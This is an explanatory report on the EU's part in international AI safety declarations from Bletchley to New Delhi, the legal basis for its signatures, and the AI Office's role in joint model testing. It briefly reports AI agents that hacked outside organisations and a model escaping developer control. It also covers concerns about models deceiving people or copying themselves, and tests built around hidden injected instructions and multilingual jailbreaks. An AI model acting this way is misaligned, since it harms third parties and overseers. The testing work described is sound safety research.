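# The European Union in International AI Safety Declarations, and Its Position Relative to the US, the UK and China

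## Who acts for the EU abroad, and what a declaration binds it to

Since November 2023, governments have met at a series of summits on artificial intelligence (AI) and issued joint texts about its risks and uses. The European Union (EU), a union of 27 member states with its own law-making institutions, has endorsed texts from these summits in its own name, and some of its member states have endorsed the same texts. The texts create no legal duties. Over the same period, the EU has adopted and begun to enforce the AI Act, a binding law that covers the most capable AI models. Understanding the EU's position on AI safety therefore requires looking at both the texts it has endorsed with other governments and what it requires of companies on its own market.

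The summits began at Bletchley Park, a country house in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain called that meeting to discuss "frontier" AI. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported that governments there used the word for highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In practice it means the strongest models of the day, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer does. Summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) followed.

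### Declarations, treaties and regulations

A declaration is a text that governments jointly sign or endorse. It creates no legal duty, but a government that ignores it may lose credibility with the others. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 documents on AI from the EU, the United Nations and other international bodies. One of them, a 2019 recommendation by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, works much like the summit texts. It addresses governments, not companies, and the countries that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to carry it out.

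A treaty creates legal duties, but only for parties that ratify it, which usually happens well after they sign. The EU, for example, signed a treaty on AI in September 2024 and did not complete its own approval until April 2026. Like declarations, treaties mostly address governments, and they affect companies when governments turn them into domestic rules.

Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties, an EU regulation applies in every member state without any national law to carry it out. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that regulations are unusual because they bind private companies on the EU market as well as governments, and because people can rely on them in ordinary national courts. The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies that sell frontier models in Europe, while the Bletchley Declaration imposes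 nothing on them.

### The Commission represents, the Council decides

The European Commission and the Council of the EU ("the Council") share the work of acting for the EU abroad. The Commission is the EU's executive, and it proposes and enforces EU law. In the Council, ministers of the member states adopt laws and settle policy, and the member states' ambassadors in Brussels prepare its decisions. The Council is distinct from the Council of Europe, a non-EU organisation of 46 states that drafts human rights treaties, and from the European Council, in which heads of state and government set the EU's general direction.

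The Commission and the Council get their powers from the Treaty on European Union (TEU). Article 17(1) makes the Commission responsible for the EU's external representation, except in the common foreign and security policy and some other cases. Article 16(1) gives policy-making to the Council, and under Article 16(6) the foreign ministers plan external action within guidelines set by the European Council. Article 13(2) limits each institution to the powers the treaties give it. A commissioner may therefore sign a text, but ministers decide the EU's policy. Signing also involves a decision, however, and these articles do not specify how much the Commission can decide as part of its role as representative.

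Article 218 TFEU sets the procedure for binding agreements. The Council authorises signature, the European Parliament gives its consent where the subject requires it, and the Council then concludes the agreement, which allows ratification. For the AI treaty, this process took almost twenty months. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council authorised signature on 28 August 2024, Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, and the Council concluded the treaty on 21 April 2026.

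Under a separate rule, Article 3(2) TFEU, only the EU can conclude an international agreement that may affect its common rules or alter their scope. If France could agree one set of duties for AI companies with Japan, and Spain another with Brazil, the rules would soon differ between member states. The Council found that the AI treaty and the AI Act largely coincide, and concluded that only the EU should join the treaty.

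That did not give the EU authority over all AI matters. Article 4(2) TEU leaves national security to each member state alone, and the AI Act exempts systems that serve only national security purposes. In the same decision, the Council of the European Union told the Commission to take no position on such systems at meetings of the treaty's parties. It added that any future agreement on AI would need its own assessment of who holds which powers.

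### *Council v Commission*: a signature is a policy decision

The treaties contain no specific procedure for non-binding texts, which include every summit declaration. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely filled this gap in *Council v Commission* (2016), case C-660/13, which concerned Swiss funding for Croatia.

Switzerland is outside the EU but has access to its internal market, and in return it agreed to contribute to development in the newer member states. It told the EU's negotiators that domestic constraints kept it from concluding a binding agreement on the money. The two sides therefore used a memorandum of understanding in 2006 to cover the ten countries that had joined in 2004, and added Bulgaria and Romania through an addendum in 2008. The Commission and the President of the Council signed both texts. In December 2012, with Croatia about to join, the Council asked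 the Commission to hold discussions with Switzerland. The Commission negotiated an addendum under which Switzerland would offer Croatia 45 million francs over five years.

On 3 October 2013 the Commission itself approved that addendum and authorised two of its members to sign for the EU. The Council and the member states objected at two meetings that month. The commissioners signed anyway on 7 November, and in December the Council sued. The court allowed ten member states to support the Council's case.

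The Commission and the Council agreed that the addendum was not binding and that Article 218 therefore did not apply. The Commission argued that the Council had already set the EU's position in 2012 and that the addendum matched it. Signing a non-binding text in line with settled policy was, in its view, an act of representation, which Article 17 assigns to the Commission. The argument had some merit. The Swiss parliament still had to approve the money, and Switzerland and Croatia still had to negotiate the arrangements, so little seemed to depend on the signature. The Council answered that signing the addendum meant accepting its content, which was a policy choice.

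The Court agreed with the Council. It held that the Commission's power to represent the EU does not settle whether it needs prior approval, and that the 2012 conclusions had allowed talks but not signature. The Court's broader reasoning is what matters for AI. Deciding to sign an agreement with another country, binding or not, requires assessing the EU's interests in its relations with that country and reconciling interests that diverge. This is policy-making, so it belongs to the Council. An earlier mandate also cannot replace approval of the final text, because nobody can know when talks open whether the result will still serve the EU.

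The judges annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in force until a new decision replaced it, because a gap might have damaged relations with Switzerland. So a signature that another government has relied on can remain in effect even if the EU's internal approval was flawed.

The ruling's scope is less certain. In the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), the Council's Legal Service gave the ambassadors a broad reading. On this reading, the Council must give explicit approval both before talks open and before signature. The rule would apply to bilateral and multilateral texts, whether they name the EU or one of its institutions as the signatory, so the Commission could not avoid a vote by signing a summit text as "the European Commission".

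But the lawyers who wrote that a decision to sign is "always and in itself" an act of policy-making represented the winning side. The Court referred only to "a non-binding agreement such as the agreement at issue" and pointed to the sum and the period that the Swiss text fixed. Most of a summit declaration is far vaguer, so the Commission might have argued that it is too vague to count as policy. That argument would probably have failed, because the Court mentioned the money only as an additional point. The Commission seems not to have tried it on the AI declarations.

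### The mandates on record

In December 2017, the secretariats of the Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service agreed on written arrangements for bringing non-binding texts to the Council in good time, according to the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017). Council papers on the AI summits refer to these arrangements. A Council vote is on record for Bletchley and Paris, and part of the process is on record for Seoul and New Delhi.

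The documented steps for Bletchley took less than a week. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023), an entry in that parliament's register of EU documents, dates the final version of the communiqué to 25 October 2023. A written vote ran from 27 to 30 October, closing two days before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2023) shows that every delegation voted in favour. The vote covered both the negotiations and the endorsement. Because the text was already final, ministers approved the negotiations after they had ended, which was not the order the Legal Service had described.

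Time was also short before the Seoul summit, which opened on 21 May 2024. The Commission asked for permission to sign three texts there on 8 May. It explained that it had combined the two steps because the organisers had told it late which documents they wanted signed. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) proposed that ministers agree on the summit's opening day and allow further adjustments that did not change the substance and intent of the EU's positions. Because this paper is a request, it does not record the ministers' vote.

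For the Paris summit, the EU came closest to following the procedure the lawyers had laid out. The Commission told the Council on 19 November 2024 that it meant to take part, and on 2 December ministers authorised negotiations. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), national officials then discussed drafts at three meetings in January 2025, and the Commission's final version incorporated their comments. The written vote closed on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) again shows all delegations in favour.

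The Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) dates the first step towards EU endorsement of the New Delhi declaration to 15 January 2026. The text went to delegations on 13 February in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), which is labelled "2nd step". On 18 February the ambassadors approved the item without discussion, including the decision to hold a written vote. The Council of the European Union's *Summary record* (2026) covers that meeting but not the written vote, and no notice of the result has surfaced. On 20 February the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) announced that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, would endorse the declaration for the EU.

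There is no known Council mandate for the two later calls on AI, the Call for Control and the Paris Call of autumn 2026, but this proves little. Council papers can appear weeks after the meetings they record, as the record of the February ambassadors' meetings is dated 9 March. The EU also needs a mandate only for a text that it joins itself.

Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still have the decisive say over non-binding commitments on AI, however many companies and organisations take part in the talks. The EU is not a state, but its signature largely fits this argument because it depends on a vote of its member states. Once a final text arrives a few days before a summit, ministers can in practice only accept or refuse it. Any influence they have over the wording comes earlier, when their officials comment on drafts.

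### Why the EU and its member states sign side by side

The member states vote on the EU's signature, and some also sign the same text themselves. The Council's papers on the summits do not explain why, but the division of powers between the EU and its member states provides a reason.

EU lawyers begin with what an agreement covers. An Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union before it rules, took this approach in a 2016 opinion on the EU's trade agreement with Singapore. Some matters belong to the EU alone by express rule, some become exclusive to it by implication under Article 3(2), and others it shares with its member states. These categories determine whether the EU can conclude an agreement without its member states.

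Texts on frontier AI often mix EU matters with national ones. The AI Act governs models on the EU market, so the EU has to speak about those, but security services answer to national governments. A statement that the UK government (2023) published on the second day at Bletchley covers both in one sentence, in which leaders representing the EU, France, Germany, Italy and other governments recognised the importance of working with companies to test new models against national security, safety and societal risks. The EU could speak about safety, but of the four named here, only the three national governments could offer anything on national security.

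The lack of legal force also makes it easier for the EU and its member states to both sign a declaration. Article 3(2) keeps member states out of agreements that could affect common EU rules, but a declaration cannot change the scope of the AI Act. The reasoning that left the AI treaty to the EU alone therefore does not obviously apply to declarations. This is an inference, not a ruling. In the Swiss case, the Council complained that the Commission had treated the addendum as a matter for the EU alone, but the Court of Justice of the European Union decided the case without settling that point.

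Neither the EU's signature nor a member state's is legally binding. Politically, they apply to different activities. The EU's endorsement states EU policy on what its institutions do, such as how the Commission supervises AI models. It does not add or remove any duties under the AI Act. A member state's signature concerns what that government controls itself, including its security services, its budget and any institute it has set up to test models. A member state that did not sign has promised nothing of its own, even if its delegation voted for the EU to endorse the text.

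In 2025, Italy voted for the EU to endorse the Paris statement but had the Council of the European Union record a reservation in the minutes. Italy said it would decide later whether to join a planned platform for public-interest AI, because not enough details about it were available yet.

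## The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

During a visit to Washington in June 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak asked US President Joe Biden to back a British summit on AI safety. BNN Bloomberg (2023) took the request as a sign that Britain was the junior partner, since the American AI industry is much larger than Britain's. Britain also had rivals in shaping global rules. Around the same time, the EU and the US announced plans to work together on a code of conduct for AI, according to *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI.

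The guest list caused an argument in Britain. James Cleverly, the foreign minister, invited China and noted that it was one of the leading nations in AI, James and Young reported for Reuters. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's party, wrote to him urging him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). On the eve of the summit, the US ambassador said the invitation was British, not American, NDTV reported. Several European leaders, including those of France and Germany, declined to attend, Science|Business reported, though both countries signed the declaration. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, attended.

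### What the governments agreed

The governments endorsed the declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI to include specialised systems whose abilities could cause harm, as well as general-purpose models. Both kinds count only if they "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

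That definition has no threshold, such as an amount of computing power. Read literally, the word "today's" sets the standard at the best models of November 2023, though governments have since let that standard rise. A regulator could hardly enforce a definition this loose, but the declaration imposes no duties to enforce.

The signatories saw two main sources of danger in these models. People might misuse them deliberately, or developers might fail to control them because the models do not do what humans intend. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the chance that AI would amplify disinformation. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Earlier in the declaration, they affirmed that more familiar concerns, including bias, privacy, fairness and human oversight, were also urgent.

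The declaration's wording on companies is softer. It assigns developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing and other measures. The governments only "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and the declaration includes no means of checking whether they do.

The agenda for later work has two parts. First, the countries would identify the risks they share, build a common scientific understanding of them, and update it as models improve. To support this, they promised to back an international network of research on frontier AI safety. Second, they would build "respective risk-based policies", including more transparency from developers, better ways to evaluate models, and more expertise inside government.

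The declaration called for "respective" policies, meaning that each country would write its own and cooperate "as appropriate". The signatories recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. On regulation, they favoured a proportionate and "pro-innovation" approach, which they said could include sorting risks into categories. This wording suited both the EU, whose draft AI Act used such categories, and Britain, which had no AI law and no plan to pass one soon. The flexibility probably made such a broad agreement possible, but it also means that nobody can use the declaration to show that one country's approach falls short of another's.

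### Twenty-eight countries and the EU

The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU. Other counts differ mainly in how they treat the EU and the host. *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives 29 governments, which matches the UK list if the EU counts as a government. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) mentions officials from 27 countries, presumably excluding Britain. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

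Six of the original 28 countries were EU member states: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. These are the EU's five largest economies plus Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. The other 21 member states, including Poland and Sweden, took part only through the EU.

The declaration lists the EU under "countries", between China and France. A note at the end defines "governments" and "countries" to include international organisations acting within their legislative or executive powers. The note allowed the EU to join a text written for states, without claiming powers that its treaties leave to the member states.

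A separate US declaration on the military use of AI, issued in February 2023, shows where those limits lie. On 1 November the US announced that 31 countries had joined it. The list in the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) includes 17 EU member states, almost three times as many as signed at Bletchley, but not the EU itself.

### Von der Leyen's four pillars

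On the second day, von der Leyen proposed a framework of four "pillars" for the most complex AI systems (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). She took several of the pillars from the history of other technologies.

- **Independent science.** Scientists need public funding and access to supercomputers so that they can evaluate AI systems, and they must be free to call out the risks. Von der Leyen's example was nuclear physics, which led both to a source of energy and to the atomic bomb.
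- **Testing standards.** Countries should develop procedures and standards for testing AI safety that are acceptable everywhere.
- **Incident reporting.** Companies should report every significant incident that results from error or misuse, and someone should follow it up. In aviation, she noted, investigators publish what they find and the industry acts on it.
- **Alerts.** "Trusted flaggers", meaning sources whose warnings authorities have reason to take seriously, should feed an international alert system. Shared warnings already help organisations contain computer viruses.

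The declaration includes the first pillar and a weaker form of the second. It does not include the other two, so von der Leyen was asking for more than the EU had just endorsed.

She also wanted the pillars to be backed by law. She argued that nobody can test a complex algorithm exhaustively, so developers must act quickly when a problem appears, both before and after they release a model. Their responsibility should grow with the model's capability and risk. But public authorities are ultimately responsible for citizens' safety, so they need binding rules and the power to intervene, as a "complement and backstop to self regulation". Companies would still act first, and the state would step in where they failed.

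But the EU did not yet have such a law. Negotiators had met on 24 October and planned another round for 6 December. In between, according to Heywood (2023) of the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports emerged of new disagreements that threatened to derail the legislation. They concerned foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. The rules most in doubt therefore covered the same models that the Bletchley summit had been convened to discuss.

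Von der Leyen said the planned AI Office could oversee the most advanced models, contribute to testing standards, investigate, and act on alerts, and that it would enforce common rules in all 27 member states. She said it should also have a "global vocation", and offered its cooperation to the new British and American AI safety institutes. The institutes would test models and write guidance, while the office would also have legal powers over companies.

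### Which pillars exist today

By late 2026 the EU had its own version of three of the pillars, but only the first was clearly in place internationally.

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support an independent scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead it, according to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023). Bengio and 95 other experts published it in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts, including Bengio, to a new standing Scientific Panel that advises the EU's AI Office, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

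Global testing standards have made the least visible progress. Several governments at Bletchley said they would work towards shared standards "in due course", and their institutes later took up some of that work. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September 2026 that leaders of 21 countries and the Commission were still calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI.

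The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. This requirement faced its first real test in autumn 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a Commission inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the law covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission then asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and where they affected the EU. If reporting worked as it does in aviation, the Commission would already have most of this information.

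The fourth pillar exists only inside the EU. One of the Scientific Panel's main tasks is to alert the AI Office to systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* also mentions a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control. The EU cannot build a wider system without other governments. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, promised that month to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, and that the EU was backing a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety.

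### What the US, Britain and China wanted

Britain wanted to be the convener, and it published a paper on frontier risks before the summit, commissioned the scientific report, and launched an AI safety institute to test new models. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the American think tank CSIS, credits Britain with creating a forum that could, at least for a time, rise above commercial and strategic rivalry. It doubts that Britain could remain an independent arbiter, because British and American interests in AI overlap heavily, and suggests that the EU or China might challenge it for the role.

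The US came with domestic policy that it hoped others would copy. Vice President Kamala Harris gave her main speech on 1 November at the US embassy in London rather than at Bletchley. NDTV reported that some Conservatives suspected an attempt to upstage Sunak, though British officials denied it. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity. But she asked whether it is not also existential for an elderly man when he loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. She argued that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

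Harris also announced the US AI Safety Institute and pointed to an executive order Biden had signed on 30 October, which would require developers of powerful models to give the government their safety test results. During the summit, the US was therefore closer than the EU to placing a binding duty on frontier developers, even though it was the EU that was arguing for binding rules. But an executive order is easier to undo than a law, and President Donald Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

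China prioritized access to AI. Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, told the summit that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI. Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters also reported that he called for AI technology to be made publicly available on open-source terms. His delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had released the month before, and asked for a larger role for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. The initiative also included a safety proposal for systems to test and evaluate risks, according to Fu's *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*.

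The declaration includes part of each position. Harris's concerns appear in the passage on bias and privacy, and the EU's in the passage on categories of risk. China's appear in the language on helping developing countries build AI capacity, but the declaration does not mention open source. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants debated open-source models, which they thought might carry particular safety risks but might also promote innovation and transparency.

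### The statement on safety testing

A smaller group agreed to a separate text on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US), the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral AI. Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain signed the declaration but are not on this list.

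The participants agreed that developers should assess new models before and after release, and that governments should ensure that someone outside the company tests them too. *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (Axios, 2023) quotes Sunak as saying that, until then, only the companies that made new models had tested them, and that they should not "mark their own homework".

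The governments made only weak commitments. They "plan", depending on their circumstances, to invest in testing and to share results where they can do so safely. The chair's summary goes further and describes an agreement on "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Companies told Britain that they would let its institute test their models in advance, but the joint statement does not oblige a company to hand over a model or to delay a release after a bad test result.

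It also gives most of the work to the countries where developers build their models. Eight of the ten companies were American, and Mistral was the only one from the EU. For most frontier models, the EU would therefore depend on tests that other governments arranged. A later reservation served the EU's interests better, as it lets governments keep their responsibility to protect citizens wherever companies deploy a model. The AI Act applies the same idea by covering foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

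China did not back the testing plan, and accounts conflict on whether it took part in the second day. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters on 2 November that Chinese representatives were not in that day's talks. The next day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting, though he had not appeared in the official photograph. The ministry would not say why China had not backed the plan. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them.

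### A declaration without deadlines

An analyst quoted in ITPro Today's *AI Safety Summit* complained that the declaration lacked actions, governance frameworks and milestones. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* calls the outcome a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". The text supports much of this criticism. The only date it gives for future action is 2024, when the governments expected to meet again.

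Hall and Ray objected instead that 27 countries might have been able to agree partly because vague long-term dangers are easier to unite around than disputes over copyright or election disinformation, which were already causing harm. The declaration mentions present harms, but its agenda for action is about frontier risk.

Defenders replied that the summit had started a process. Britain announced two further summits, in South Korea and France, and the participants put off their more ambitious ideas until then. Some had suggested requiring developers to prove certain models safe before release, or having governments test models during training. It was never realistic to settle such questions in two days. The analyst in ITPro Today made a similar point about the AI Act, which the EU had proposed in 2021 and still had not finished. The process also produced the two later summits and the report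 from Bengio's group.

The other defence was that China had signed. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) noted that concern about the risks of advanced AI was less common in China than in the West. China's agreement that catastrophic harm was possible was therefore significant. CSIS argued that it gave the signatories a common language for discussing shared interests. This defence holds for the description of the risks but is much weaker for action against them, because China stayed out of the one text at Bletchley that dealt with testing in any detail.

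Several participants said at the summit that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Governments left that question to later meetings, but EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, five weeks after Bletchley.

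## The Seoul texts of 2024 and the network of AI safety institutes

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley. Governments issued three texts there, and China signed none of them. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annex on cooperation in AI safety science. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. Sixteen companies made their own safety commitments, which the leaders noted in the declaration.

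The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the signatories of all three texts. France, Germany and Italy signed all three, while the Netherlands and Spain signed only the ministers' statement. The other 22 member states, including Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, took part only through the EU. Press counts were less precise. Stieffatre's *At AI Seoul Summit, Member States and internet multinationals make safety commitments* gave 27 countries for the summit as a whole but "around 20" for a pledge on risk thresholds, which is part of the ministers' statement.

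### What Seoul added to Bletchley

At Bletchley, the signatories had accepted that each country would write its own AI policy. The leaders in Seoul added that these policies should work together. They endorsed a risk-based approach and "interoperability between AI governance frameworks", but did not define interoperability. On a plausible reading, a company could test or document a model once and use the results under several countries' rules, even if those rules differed. The EU could therefore sign without changing the AI Act, and the US and Britain could sign without passing a similar law. But the leaders did not say which framework takes precedence if two conflict, so the clause cannot settle a dispute over EU law.

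The Seoul texts widened the agenda beyond safety to include innovation and inclusivity. They also backed the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 group of rich democracies had drawn up for developers of advanced AI.

The ministers were more specific about danger. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The Bletchley signatories had described similar dangers but had not planned to identify thresholds.

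The ministers also recognised their growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own jurisdictions. Few companies build such models in the EU, so this role covers far fewer models there than the AI Act, which also applies to foreign ones.

### From the annex to the network

The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), concerns science rather than rules. In it, the leaders said they wanted their countries' technical methods to be compatible. They listed optional steps, including exchanging tests and data sets, monitoring safety incidents, and sharing information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate". They also stated a "shared ambition" to develop an international network among key partners.

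The EU and the US had already announced in April 2024 that the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute would work together on evaluation tools, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, launched the wider network in Seoul, and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) dates its first meeting, in San Francisco, to 21 and 22 November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said in its mission statement that it was building on the annex.

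The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. This group differed slightly from the annex's signatories. Kenya joined although it had signed only the ministers' statement. Germany and Italy had signed the annex but were only potential members, and neither has joined since. France is therefore the only EU member state with its own seat.

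The network's founders described themselves as AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices". The second phrase covered the EU, which had no separate safety institute and was represented by its AI Office. The leaders had prepared for this in Seoul by including "supervisory bodies" among the institutions that should cooperate on safety research.

### A regulator among testers

The Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024. According to the OECD, the office oversees the enforcement of the AI Act and represents the Commission in international forums, including the network. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, lists regulation as the AI Office's first function, and research and development as the first function of the British and American institutes.

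*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI Office with Britain's institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both develop tests for general-purpose models and watch for unforeseen risks. Only the AI Office helps apply rules and investigates possible infringements.

This difference affects how much a company is likely to show each body. A company that gives a research institute early access to a model can expect technical feedback. If it gives the AI Office the same access, a bad result could lead to an investigation. The company may also hesitate to show a problem to another institute that might pass the results to the AI Office. It is unclear how strongly this incentive affects companies.

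A regulator, however, depends less on trust. UK AISI needs companies to agree to testing before release, while the AI Office can use its legal powers to seek information from companies that don't want to cooperate.

Thurnherr and colleagues proposed dividing the work by how sensitive it is. The AI Office and UK AISI could test released models together, agree on what counts as an incident, and meet to interpret results. Under the proposal, they should work separately on evaluations that require sensitive information or special access to a model, partly because UK AISI handles companies' proprietary information. This is a sensible way to protect confidential material, but the AI Office would learn the least from its partners about unreleased models, for which an early warning would be most valuable.

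At first, the AI Office's more immediate problem was a lack of capacity. Thurnherr and colleagues reported in March 2025 that UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had done no technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed the office's difficulty recruiting to low pay, a slow hiring process and pressure to represent all the member states. The safety unit had no head when that article was published.

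### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. They were mainly meant to find out how institutes in different countries could get comparable results, not to decide whether particular models were safe.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tests | AI Office's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, performance in 14 languages | None |
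| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity tasks | Comments on the discussions and the cybersecurity analysis |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Anonymised models working as agents | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cybersecurity tasks | Ran cybersecurity tests and analysed the records |

In the pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same mathematics test but got different scores. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore first measured 89.9%, against 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the US. The teams compared their code and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on how long it could reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

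On the reading test, the American score was almost ten points higher than the British one. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining its instructions. A regulator that relied on a foreign score without knowing these details could misjudge a model badly. Legal interoperability therefore depends on technical agreement about how to run tests.

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether models' safeguards worked outside English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages, though generally within about 10–15% of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. In some languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili,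 models gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

The institutes used another AI model to grade the answers and had people check its grades. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model and the human checkers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. In a separate part of the exercise, Britain tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) warned against treating any of the results as evidence that a model was safe or fit for release. The AI Office could learn about methods from this exercise, but could hardly base a decision about a company on the results.

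The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks per language, which the agents carried out with simulated tools. Some requests were openly harmful. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were innocent but easy to handle unsafely, such as a request to post a set of messages when one of them contained a password.

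One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by using its tools incorrectly. Automated grading was also less reliable than before. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two grading models disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were usually too lenient. The disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

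In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the AI Office and Australia tested two open-source models on 119 hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time to see what affected the score. Most changes made little difference, and agents that could process twice as much text solved almost no additional puzzles. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. Faults in the test environment affected 13–40% of the failed puzzles, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

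The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) stressed that the AI Office was one of only three members to run these evaluations and credited it with "deep technical expertise". Adan and colleagues, who recorded each member's role in all three exercises, describe a more modest contribution. They found that the AI Office had run models in one exercise and designed no new tests, which they call "execution without design". They also caution that the reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than that of other participants.

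The exercise shows that the AI Office could run demanding tests by mid-2025, only months after it had reportedly run none. But anyone could download the two models it tested, so the exercise is not evidence that companies trusted the office with their most sensitive models.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

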